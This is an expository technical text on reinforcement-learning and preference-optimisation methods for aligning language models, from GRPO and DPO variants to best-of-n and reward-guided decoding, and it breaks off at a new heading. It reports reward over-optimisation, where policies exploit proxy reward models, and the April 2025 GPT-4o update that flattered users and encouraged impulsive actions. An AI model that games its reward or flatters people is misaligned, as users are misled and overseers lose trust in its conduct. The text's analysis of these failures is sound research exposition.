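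They therefore treated the whole answer as a single action with a single reward and went back to REINFORCE. In tests on summarising and on helpful and harmless dialogue, this simpler method beat PPO's win rate by 3.2% to 20.3%. A variant, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), also did well. It samples several answers to the same prompt and, for each answer, uses the average reward of the others as the baseline. Leaving out an answer's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that answer, so the update remains correct on average.

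Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced in the same month, also compares answers to one prompt. It keeps PPO's ratio and clipping, but computes the advantage from the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

For four answers with rewards 2, 4, 6 and 8, the average reward is 5. The squared distances from that average are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which average 5, so the standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24.

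| Reward | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.00 | −4.00 | −1.34 |
| 4 | 5.33 | −1.33 | −0.45 |
| 6 | 4.67 | 1.33 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.34 |

The answer with reward 4 gets a negative advantage, although its reward is positive, because the advantage depends only on how the answer compares with the model's other attempts. This suits reward models, which learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt and have an arbitrary zero point.

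The low-scoring answers themselves seem to be useful. Ahmadian and colleagues also tested RAFT, which samples several answers, keeps the one with the highest reward and fine-tunes on it. RLOO learns from the discarded answers too, and it did better on every dataset and model they tried. Because both methods use fresh answers from the model, this result supports the advocates' claim about learning from mistakes more directly than a comparison with supervised fine-tuning does.

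GRPO also adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of the reward, to avoid complicating the calculation of the advantages. For its main run, the DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 answers per question and made one update per batch. With only one update, the ratio is still 1 when the gradient is computed, so clipping should have had no effect there either.

Dropping the value model makes credit assignment coarser. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so "It" and "could" would get equal credit in the headache example, and a sound first step in a failed proof is penalized as much as the error that ruined it. Much of this averages out over many samples, because sound first steps appear more often in proofs that succeed. DeepSeekMath also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, which gives finer credit but needs a reward model that can judge unfinished work.

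When all the rewards in a group are equal, GRPO learns nothing from them. If all four answers score 5, each reward minus the average is zero, and so is every advantage. (Software adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Only the KL term, if there is one, still changes the weights. With a program that marks answers right or wrong, this happens whenever the model gets every attempt right or every attempt wrong. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight contains no correct answer in 92% of cases, and a group of 64 contains none in 53%. Large groups therefore help most on hard problems. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes how to waste fewer updates by storing answers with non-zero advantages and updating the model only when there are enough of them to fill a batch, though the model still has to generate the groups that turn out to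 be useless.

### Repairs to GRPO

GRPO spread quickly, and its users found faults in it. One is that it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rewards of 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03 therefore produce the same advantages as 2, 4, 6 and 8, although differences of a hundredth may be only noise in the reward model. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") drops the division, so that small differences produce small updates. For rewards of 2, 4, 6 and 8, its advantages are −3, −1, 1 and 3, which are three quarters of the RLOO advantages. Lambert notes a drawback. When only one attempt in many solves a problem, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it enlarges the update. Dr. GRPO gives less weight to these rare successes, which can be the most valuable part of the batch.

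GRPO also gives long wrong answers too small a penalty per token, because it averages the loss within each answer before averaging across answers. If a wrong answer of 100 tokens and one of 1,000 tokens both have an advantage of −1, the penalty per token is 0.01 in the short answer and 0.001 in the long one. As a result, the model can start to ramble. Dr. GRPO instead divides every answer's summed loss by the same constant, and DAPO, another successor, averages over all the tokens in the batch. With either change, a token has the same weight whether its answer is long or short.

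DAPO also raises the upper clipping limit but not the lower one, a change known as "clip-higher". The upper limit mainly holds back the unusual choices that a model needs to explore. If the limit is 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 stops contributing to the update once its probability reaches 0.012, whereas a token at 0.90 never reaches the limit, since that would take a probability of 1.08. DAPO also filters out groups with equal rewards while sampling, much as *Rewarding the Unlikely* does.

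GSPO and CISPO deal with token ratios that can fluctuate in very long answers and in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Suppose the tokens of a four-token answer have ratios of 1.5, 1.0, 0.9 and 1.0, and the answer has a positive advantage. GRPO clips the first token, so the model learns nothing from it, even if it was the step that made the answer right. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the four, which is 1.08. It clips or keeps the answer as a whole, which makes sense when the reward is also for the whole answer. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba used GSPO for its Qwen3 models. CISPO keeps a separate ratio for each token but caps only the weight on the token's gradient, so the first token would still contribute to the update,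 with a weight of, say, 1.2 instead of 1.5.

These last two repairs seem to contradict the finding that clipping hardly matters, probably because of a difference in scale. Ahmadian and colleagues trained fairly small models to write short answers, while GSPO and CISPO came from organisations training very large models. Lambert thinks these methods bring less benefit in small academic experiments.

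Efforts to speed up training add to the instability. Reasoning models can write 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer, and one slow answer can leave most of the chips waiting. Many developers therefore generate answers and update the weights at the same time on separate chips, so the "model's own answers" actually come from a slightly outdated version of it. Even with identical weights, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities. A common correction, truncated importance sampling, multiplies each token's loss by the ratio of the two probabilities, up to a cap such as 2.

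### When the reward is wrong

The main objection to this approach is that all of these algorithms raise the score whether or not the score is right. The advocates' second argument is that a reward can score answers that no dataset contains, but a reward model is least reliable on those answers. Training a policy to get high scores therefore tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

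Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking human preferences throughout a training run would have required an enormous number of human labels, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then used PPO to train a policy against each proxy and recorded the policy's scores from both the proxy and the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

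The gold score followed a simple curve, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

gold reward = d × (α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is about 7. It falls to 0.98 at a divergence of 25, and at about 55 the policy is no better than it was at the start of training, even though its proxy score is the highest so far.

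Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy was no quicker to exploit the reward model. This is mildly reassuring, though the comparison covered only two policy sizes, both GPT-3 models.

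Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the largest possible gain grows roughly as:

√(min(log M, K))

Here M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. More optimisation helps while K is below log M. Beyond that point, the comparisons contain no more information to exploit, and further optimisation risks over-optimisation. Because the threshold grows only with the logarithm of M, collecting more comparisons raises it slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million multiplies log M by 1.5 and increases the largest possible gain by only about 22%.

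The team tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. These experiments are more persuasive than the proof, which assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of another. Real reward models rely on similarities between answers. The team selected the best of several samples or reweighted the starting policy directly, rather than using PPO or GRPO. Gao and colleagues had found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. The general pattern probably holds for PPO, but these tests don't justify using the same budget.

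### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months after these methods became standard for reasoning models, OpenAI had to withdraw a model that its own reward signals had made sycophantic. The model was an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and was released on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

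OpenAI gave its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models with a weighted mixture of reward signals covering correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal looked useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company called this an early assessment. It did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

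OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem before release, and none of them measured sycophancy. The model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, as one would expect since it was trained to be liked. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the results were positive. The company later said this decision was wrong.

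In Gao's experiment, the proxy was an imperfect copy of the right target, so a better copy helped. The thumbs signal instead measured whether people enjoyed an answer when they read it, and collecting more thumbs would only have measured that more precisely.

### How far the remedies work

The standard defence is the KL penalty, but in experiments by Gao and colleagues it had the same effect as stopping the run early. When they varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance without improving the gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. Stopping early is still valuable, but developers have to know when to stop, and outside a laboratory they have no gold model to check against. Aouad and colleagues propose a rule that bases the budget on the amount of preference data,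 which developers know, and on how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others, which they would have to estimate.

A KL penalty also discourages a policy from moving away from the reference model, whether the change is good or bad. It works well against the gibberish seen in early experiments, because gibberish is very improbable under the reference model. Flattery is fluent and common in human writing, so a policy can probably become much more sycophantic without moving far. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

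Improving the reward model addresses the problem more directly. Besides making it larger, developers can update it during training. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that repeatedly retrains the reward model on the policy's latest answers, mixed with 10% of older data, and then resets the reference model to the current policy. The retraining keeps the reward model accurate on the policy's current answers. Aouad and colleagues also cite work on combining several reward models and on deliberately scoring uncertain answers low, and report that both reduce the damage. Combining models helps when they make different mistakes, but it does little against a bias that they all learn from the same raters, such as a preference for agreement.

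Checkable rewards come closest to preventing exploitation where they apply. Flattery does not raise a policy's score when a program does the grading, and a program that compares an answer with the correct one stays as accurate when the policy moves away from its starting point. This is a large part of why reinforcement learning has had its greatest successes in mathematics and programming, and why many developers there now do without a KL penalty. But most guidelines about behaviour have no such definite answer to check. Splitting a guideline into narrow yes-or-no questions, as OpenAI did with its rule-based rewards, leaves less room for exploitation, though a language model still has to answer the questions.

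Developers rely on catching the remaining bad behaviour between training and release. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let personality or honesty problems block a launch even when user ratings are good, and give more weight to its expert testers' impressions. It also accepted that its evaluations will not catch every fault and that some will show up only once a model is in wide use.

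## The case for learning directly from preference pairs

PPO trains the policy against a separate reward model and needs new answers at every step. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford argued that learning from preferences requires neither. For any reward, the KL-penalised objective has a known best policy, so a developer with preference pairs can search directly for the policy whose implied rewards best explain those preferences. This turns a reinforcement learning problem into a classification problem, in which the model learns to predict which of two answers people preferred. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), needs only the policy, the frozen reference model and a dataset collected before training starts.

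### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the formula for the best policy:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)

Solving for the reward gives:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The obstacle is Z(x), a sum over every possible answer. However, the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. If y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one, β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels:

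r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β log(π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))

The sigmoid of this difference is the probability that a person prefers y_w. Putting the policy in training, π, in place of π* and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

This is the loss used to train a reward model, with the reward model's score replaced by the implicit reward, which is β times a log-ratio.

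The rewards can be recovered from the policy in the question about using ten percent of the brain. With β = 2, the best policy changed the three answers' probabilities from 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 to 0.35, 0.46 and 0.19. Their implicit rewards are −0.72, 0.28 and 1.28, which are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with 0.72 subtracted from each. That constant is β log Z(x), and it does not affect any comparison. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this holds generally, so replacing the reward model with a policy does not restrict which preferences the method can represent.

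DPO's equivalence with RLHF holds at the exact optimum. When data is limited and training only approximately optimizes the network, DPO and PPO can produce different policies from the same preferences.

### One pair and its gradient

Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 nats (units of natural logarithm) relative to the reference model, and lowered that of the rejected answer by 1 nat. The preferred answer is now about 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference model, and the rejected answer about 0.37 times. With β = 0.1, the margin between their implicit rewards is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. The sigmoid of 0.3 is 0.574, and the loss is about 0.55. At the start of training, when the policy and the reference model were identical, the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.69.

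Each update moves the weights in this direction:

β · sigmoid(−margin) · (gradient of log π(y_w|x) − gradient of log π(y_l|x))

The part in brackets makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The sigmoid factor scales the update. It starts at 0.5, is 0.43 for this pair, and would be 0.05 at a margin of 3. At a margin of −3, where the implicit reward favours the rejected answer, it would be 0.95. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this factor, the model could degenerate. The drawback is that a pair with the wrong label gets the same large update as a pair the policy has failed to learn, because the factor does not distinguish between them.

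### Why developers adopted DPO

The 2023 experiments suggested that the simpler method did not reduce quality. In one experiment, the models continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier provided the true reward. Over 22 training runs with various methods, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even compared with PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. In another, the models summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human judges who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had seen in this training, the win rates against human-written summaries were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

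These models had at most 6 billion parameters, and DPO's inventors ran the comparisons. For dialogue, they tried a publicly available PPO model but could not get it to beat Pythia-2.8B, the pretrained model they started DPO training from. They instead compared DPO with choosing the best of 128 samples and found it about as good. A better-tuned PPO might have done better.

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) offer different evidence that a learned reward model may be unnecessary. They ran a version of PPO on fixed data, with a reward of +1 for every preferred answer and −1 for every rejected one. This version did as well as DPO on every model they tried except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters. But on models of up to 7 billion parameters, none of the preference methods added much to supervised fine-tuning.

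Meta was the most prominent early adopter of DPO. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta also tried PPO-style methods but found that DPO required less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Meta used DPO in several rounds of post-training, on models of up to 405 billion parameters, and collected new preference data between rounds.

Some open models from 2025 also used DPO. The released chat versions of SmolLM2, a family of small models from Hugging Face, had already been trained with it, so Najafi and Fyshe (2025) trained their own for *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*. Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, had a DPO stage between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with checked rewards, as Tülu 3 did. In these models, DPO is an intermediate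 step that takes little compute and no longer a substitute for reinforcement learning. In 2026, Song and Zeng and colleagues still present DPO as a standard method alongside PPO and GRPO, which is evidence that it has a place in research but not that the newest models use it.

### Four variants

DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry model, paired answers, a reference model and, usually, a separate round of supervised fine-tuning. The best-known related methods each remove at least one of these requirements.

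Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) drops the Bradley-Terry assumption. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if people always prefer one answer to another, the Bradley-Terry model can fit this only with an infinite difference in reward. The best DPO policy then gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, however large β is, so the KL penalty has no effect. Labels can easily be unanimous by chance, even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three raters will all choose it 51% of the time, and many datasets have only one label per pair. Ordinary RLHF is less affected because developers regularise the reward model, and its scores stay finite in practice. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

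IPO replaces the DPO loss with a squared error:

loss = (log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1, the target gap is 5 nats. The pair in the earlier example has a gap of 3 nats and a loss of 4. A gap of 7 nats would have the same loss, so training also shrinks gaps that exceed the target. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and people always prefer the first, IPO gives the first answer a probability of 0.62 with β = 1 and 0.99 with β = 0.1, while DPO pushes it toward 1 in both cases. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) builds a safety-training method on IPO for this reason. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO in its theoretical analysis because its solution separates the effect of the sampled answers from that of the reference model. Azar and colleagues, however, tested IPO only on toy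 problems with three or four possible answers.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) does away with pairs. It needs only a label for each answer, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ethayarajh and colleagues based it on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. In its basic form, with equal weights for good and bad answers, the loss is:

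good answer: 1 − sigmoid(β(r − z))
bad answer: 1 − sigmoid(β(z − r))

Here r is log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), and z, the reference point, is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. If z is 1 and β is 0.1, a good answer with r = 2 has a loss of 0.475, and a bad one with r = −1 has a loss of 0.450. A policy cannot reduce its loss much by changing its output indiscriminately, because that also raises z. Sampling new answers to measure z would be slow, so the software estimates it by pairing prompts in the batch with answers to other prompts.

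KTO's gradient shrinks both for answers the policy has learned and for those it gets badly wrong. This protects KTO from wrong labels, to which DPO gives the most weight, but it may also make KTO ignore examples that are difficult but correctly labelled. In one test on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO beat DPO even after the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers and raised the weight on the rest. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to train reasoning models to be more factual. KTO can use plentiful data, but these include the kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI believes helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and changing the loss doesn't fix that problem.

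Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) removes both the reference model and the separate round of supervised fine-tuning. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, noticed that when they fine-tuned a small model only on preferred answers, the rejected answers became more likely too, since both were in the same conversational style. They therefore added a penalty to the supervised loss:

loss = −log P(y_w) − λ log sigmoid(log(odds(y_w) / odds(y_l)))

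P is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, and the odds are P / (1 − P). If P is 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67. The supervised part of the loss is then 0.69 and the penalty is 0.51, which a λ of 0.1 reduces to 0.05. Training therefore mostly teaches the model to imitate the preferred answer and only lightly discourages the rejected one. The pretrained 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 won 71.8% of comparisons on the first version of AlpacaEval, an automated test of chat answers, after training with ORPO, compared with 50.6% after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO.

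Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) keeps the supervised stage but removes the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced the implicit reward with the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and required the preferred answer to win by a margin γ:

loss = −log sigmoid(β · average log π(y_w|x) − β · average log π(y_l|x) − γ)

Suppose the averages are −0.8 and −1.1, β is 2 and γ is 1. The difference of 0.3, multiplied by β, gives the preferred answer a lead of 0.6. This is less than the margin γ, so the loss is still 0.91. SimPO has no KL term, so it relies on a low learning rate, varied data and the tendency of language models to retain earlier training to keep the policy near its starting point. *MDPO* (2025) adapts SimPO for mathematical reasoning.

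Meng and colleagues compared all these methods on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against its own. The scores below are length-adjusted win rates for two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. One had only supervised fine-tuning on open data, and the other was Mistral's instruction-tuned release.

| Method | What it removes from DPO | Open SFT model | Mistral's release |
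|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 8.4% | 17.1% |
| DPO | – | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| IPO | Bradley-Terry assumption | 11.8% | 20.3% |
| KTO | Paired answers | 13.1% | 24.5% |
| ORPO | Reference model and SFT stage | 14.7% | 24.5% |
| SimPO | Reference model | 21.5% | 32.1% |

SimPO's designers ran this comparison, and SimPO's lead was smaller on other tests. On Arena-Hard, a set of technical problems, SimPO scored 21.0% with Mistral's release and ORPO 20.8%. KTO's designers found a different ranking on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, where a Mistral-based model scored 53.5% after KTO, 40.0% after DPO and 36.5% after ORPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that no single loss is best everywhere, and the conflicting results support them. IPO's low scores also suggest that overfitting when preferences are certain, though real in theory, was not the main limit on DPO's performance on these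 tests.

### Both answers can become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two answers, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, if the rejected answer's probability falls further. The probability taken from these two has to go to other answers, and the loss does not measure which ones.

Suppose a user makes a harmful request. The reference model gives a full refusal a probability of 0.50, a curt refusal 0.40 and a compliant answer 0.10, and the raters preferred the full refusal to the curt one. Suppose training then changes these invented probabilities to 0.30, 0.01 and 0.69. The log probability of the full refusal falls by 0.5 nats and that of the curt refusal by 3.7. With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.55, the same as in the earlier example, but the model now complies more than two thirds of the time.

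*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement and shows that it occurs in real training. Training a model on preference pairs to refuse unsafe prompts could shift probability from the preferred refusals to answers with the opposite meaning. The problem arises when the two answers in a pair are too similar. The paper introduces a measure of this similarity, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which compares the network's internal representations of the two answers. Filtering out the pairs with high scores prevented the shift.

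Filtering out similar pairs is awkward for written guidelines, which often depend on small differences in wording. "You have a migraine" and "It could be migraine" are nearly identical, but only the second follows the guideline on medical advice. A similarity filter might discard the pairs that show this difference most clearly. Another repair keeps these pairs and adds a supervised loss on the preferred answer, which rises if that answer's probability falls. Meta did this for Llama 3, and ORPO has such a term built in. Ethayarajh and colleagues also warn that too high a learning rate makes the implicit rewards of both good and bad answers fall.

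### A low loss does not guarantee a better policy

The implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed from the reference model, but how often users see that answer depends on the probability itself. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a model can achieve a perfect loss and still give the rejected answer a higher probability. If the rejected answer's log-probability is 8 nats higher under the reference model and IPO's target is a shift of 5 nats, the loss reaches zero with the rejected answer still 3 nats higher, or about 20 times as likely.

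The original objective requires some of these wrong orderings. In the example about the brain, the best policy for β = 2 still gave the false answer a higher probability than the best answer, because it had to stay near the reference model. A wrong order is not always a training failure, but it means a developer cannot judge the policy by its loss. SimPO addresses this by training on the average log-probability directly, so that the training score corresponds more closely to what the model tends to generate. For IPO to order every pair correctly, its target gap has to be large enough to overcome the reference model's bias on each one.

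In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) identify a further problem with DPO, IPO and similar losses. Suppose the reference model already answers medical questions ideally but legal questions badly. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any such loss that improves the legal answers must also move the medical answers away from the ideal. This is because these losses apply the same restraint to every prompt, and nearly any set of preferences pushes the model away from the reference. The theorem does not quantify the damage, which may often be small. Their alternative, EXPO, drops the implicit reward and uses separate terms for fitting preferences and staying near the reference model. They report higher win rates than DPO-based methods on real preference data.

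### Length bias

The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so long answers can produce large margins from small changes per token. If each token's log-probability rises by 0.02 nats, a 100-token answer gains 2 nats and a 500-token answer gains 10. When raters or AI judges also tend to prefer longer answers, the policy can learn to write at length instead of learning what made the answers good.

DPO's effect on answer length depends on the starting model. When Ethayarajh and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning, DPO made answers much longer, and the models rambled and invented whole conversations. KTO kept the length about the same. But when Meng and colleagues applied DPO to an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, its answers became about 3% shorter.

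One fix, R-DPO, adds a term to the margin inside the sigmoid, proportional to the difference in length between the two answers. If the preferred answer is 200 tokens longer and the coefficient is 0.005, the pair starts with a margin of 1 instead of 0, and its first gradient is about half as large. The model therefore learns less from pairs in which the longer answer won. SimPO instead divides each answer's log-probability by its length. In tests without this step, the model tended to write longer and worse answers.

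### Data that go out of date

A fixed dataset contains only answers from the models used to generate it. If those were other models, the policy may rarely produce similar answers, and even pairs from the policy itself become less relevant as it changes. For example, a model that has learned not to say "You have a migraine" might start hiding the diagnosis among caveats, and a dataset collected before training would probably contain no examples of this.

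As a partial fix for pairs that come from other models, Rafailov and colleagues recommended fine-tuning on the preferred answers first and using the result as the reference model. Song describes several later methods that reweight examples during training. WPO gives less weight to pairs that the current policy is unlikely to write, and TIS-DPO adjusts the weights token by token. These methods reduce the influence of irrelevant pairs but cannot supply a comparison that the dataset lacks. Meng and colleagues created new pairs for their instruction-tuned models. They had the starting model write five answers to each prompt, then paired the best and worst as judged by a separate ranking model. Iterative DPO repeats this process as the policy changes, which brings back much of the sampling that DPO was meant to avoid.

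## The case for control at decoding time

PPO and DPO change a model's weights to make good answers more common. Decoding-time control instead changes how software generates or selects answers. Its advocates point out that the formula for the best policy only reweights answers the reference model can already give. If a model already gives a good answer one time in ten, a program can generate several answers and keep the best one.

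Developers can also change the reward without retraining the model. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) note in *ARGS* that developers using PPO must repeat the training whenever the reward model changes. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, changed the reward during generation. Rewarding helpful and harmless answers had made the model's answers longer, so they added a penalty for length. This kept the length steady without further training, but somewhat reduced the quality of the answers.

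### Best-of-n

Best-of-n generates n answers to a prompt and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. In the example about using ten percent of the brain, the reference model gives the best of the three answers 10% of the time. With n = 16, the software returns that answer if it appears in any of the 16 samples, so its probability rises to 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%. The user sees the false answer only if all 16 samples give it, which happens about once in 65,000 tries.

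Researchers long used this formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the reference model:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula gives only an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact when every answer is so improbable that the model rarely writes the same one twice, but it can be much too high when there are few possible answers. The true divergence in the brain example is 1.57 nats, and with two equally likely answers it never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is.

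They also show that the selected answer beats a fresh sample from the reference model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16. Each of the 17 samples is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh one wins one time in 17.

Best-of-n comes very close to the optimum of the shared objective. In the brain example, best-of-16 gets an average reward of 1.815, while the best possible policy with the same KL divergence, which corresponds to a β of about 0.33, gets 1.819.

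This is because best-of-n has nearly the same form as the optimum. Let u be the share of the reference model's answers that score lower than a given answer. If no single answer is common, best-of-n multiplies that answer's probability by about n · u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 samples must all score lower. This factor equals n · e^((n−1) · ln u), so best-of-n is the optimal policy for a reward of ln u, with β = 1/(n − 1). It therefore optimises an answer's rank instead of its raw score. For n = 16, an answer that beats 99% of the others becomes about 14 times as likely, while a median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

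*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, in a simplified model whose tokens are independent, best-of-n approaches the optimum as answers get longer and n grows with them. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the analysis to models in which each token depends on earlier ones. Best-of-n can still fall short of the optimum when n is small, as it does until n is about 50 in an example from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025). That paper's alternative draws one of the n answers at random, with high-scoring answers much more likely to be chosen, and its distance from the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

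Like GRPO, best-of-n gains little when good answers are so rare that most sets of samples contain none.

### Changing the probability of each token

Best-of-n judges only finished answers, whereas reward-guided decoding adjusts the choice of every token. In ARGS, the software takes the k most likely next tokens, adds each one in turn to the text so far, and has a reward model score the result. It then computes:

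score = log-probability of the token + w × reward

The software picks the token with the highest score, or samples in a way that favours high scores. The weight w sets how much the reward counts, and w = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

Controlled decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, uses a prediction in place of the reward. A small extra network, the prefix scorer, reads the unfinished answer and estimates what reward it would earn if the reference model completed it. PPO's value model does a similar job during training. The rule is:

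new probability ∝ reference probability × e^(w × predicted reward)

The researchers prove that this is the best policy for a token-by-token version of the shared objective.

Suppose a user has described a throbbing headache and the model has written "It". The next word could be "is", which usually leads to a diagnosis, or "could" or "may", which usually don't. These are invented numbers:

| Next token | Reference probability | Predicted reward | New probability, w = 1 | New probability, w = 2 |
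|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| could | 0.25 | 1.3 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| may | 0.15 | 1.1 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

For w = 2, the factor for "could" is e^2.6, or 13.5, and multiplying it by 0.25 gives 3.37. The other two tokens come to 0.60 and 1.35. Dividing each by the total of 5.32 gives the last column. The software appends the chosen token and repeats the calculation for the next one.

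Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, using Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The average reward was 19.56% higher than with ordinary decoding, and GPT-4 rated the ARGS answer at least as good on 64.33% of prompts. The reward comparison favors ARGS because the same reward model guided the decoding and scored the answers. When they raised w too far, even that reward began to fall.

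A more basic problem is that reward models learn from complete answers but here must score partial ones, such as "It could". *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained only on full answers may give partial ones arbitrary scores. The paper's remedy is to train on partial answers too, which assumes that each is as good or bad as the full answer it came from. That assumption often fails, since good and bad answers can begin with the same words.

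*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ARGS, this remedy and controlled decoding on Llama-3.2-3B. When separate reward models did the scoring, all three methods made the model's answers less helpful, but also less harmful, than its answers without guidance. Controlled decoding did best of the three, probably because its scorer learns to predict the final reward.

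### Choosing between blocks of text

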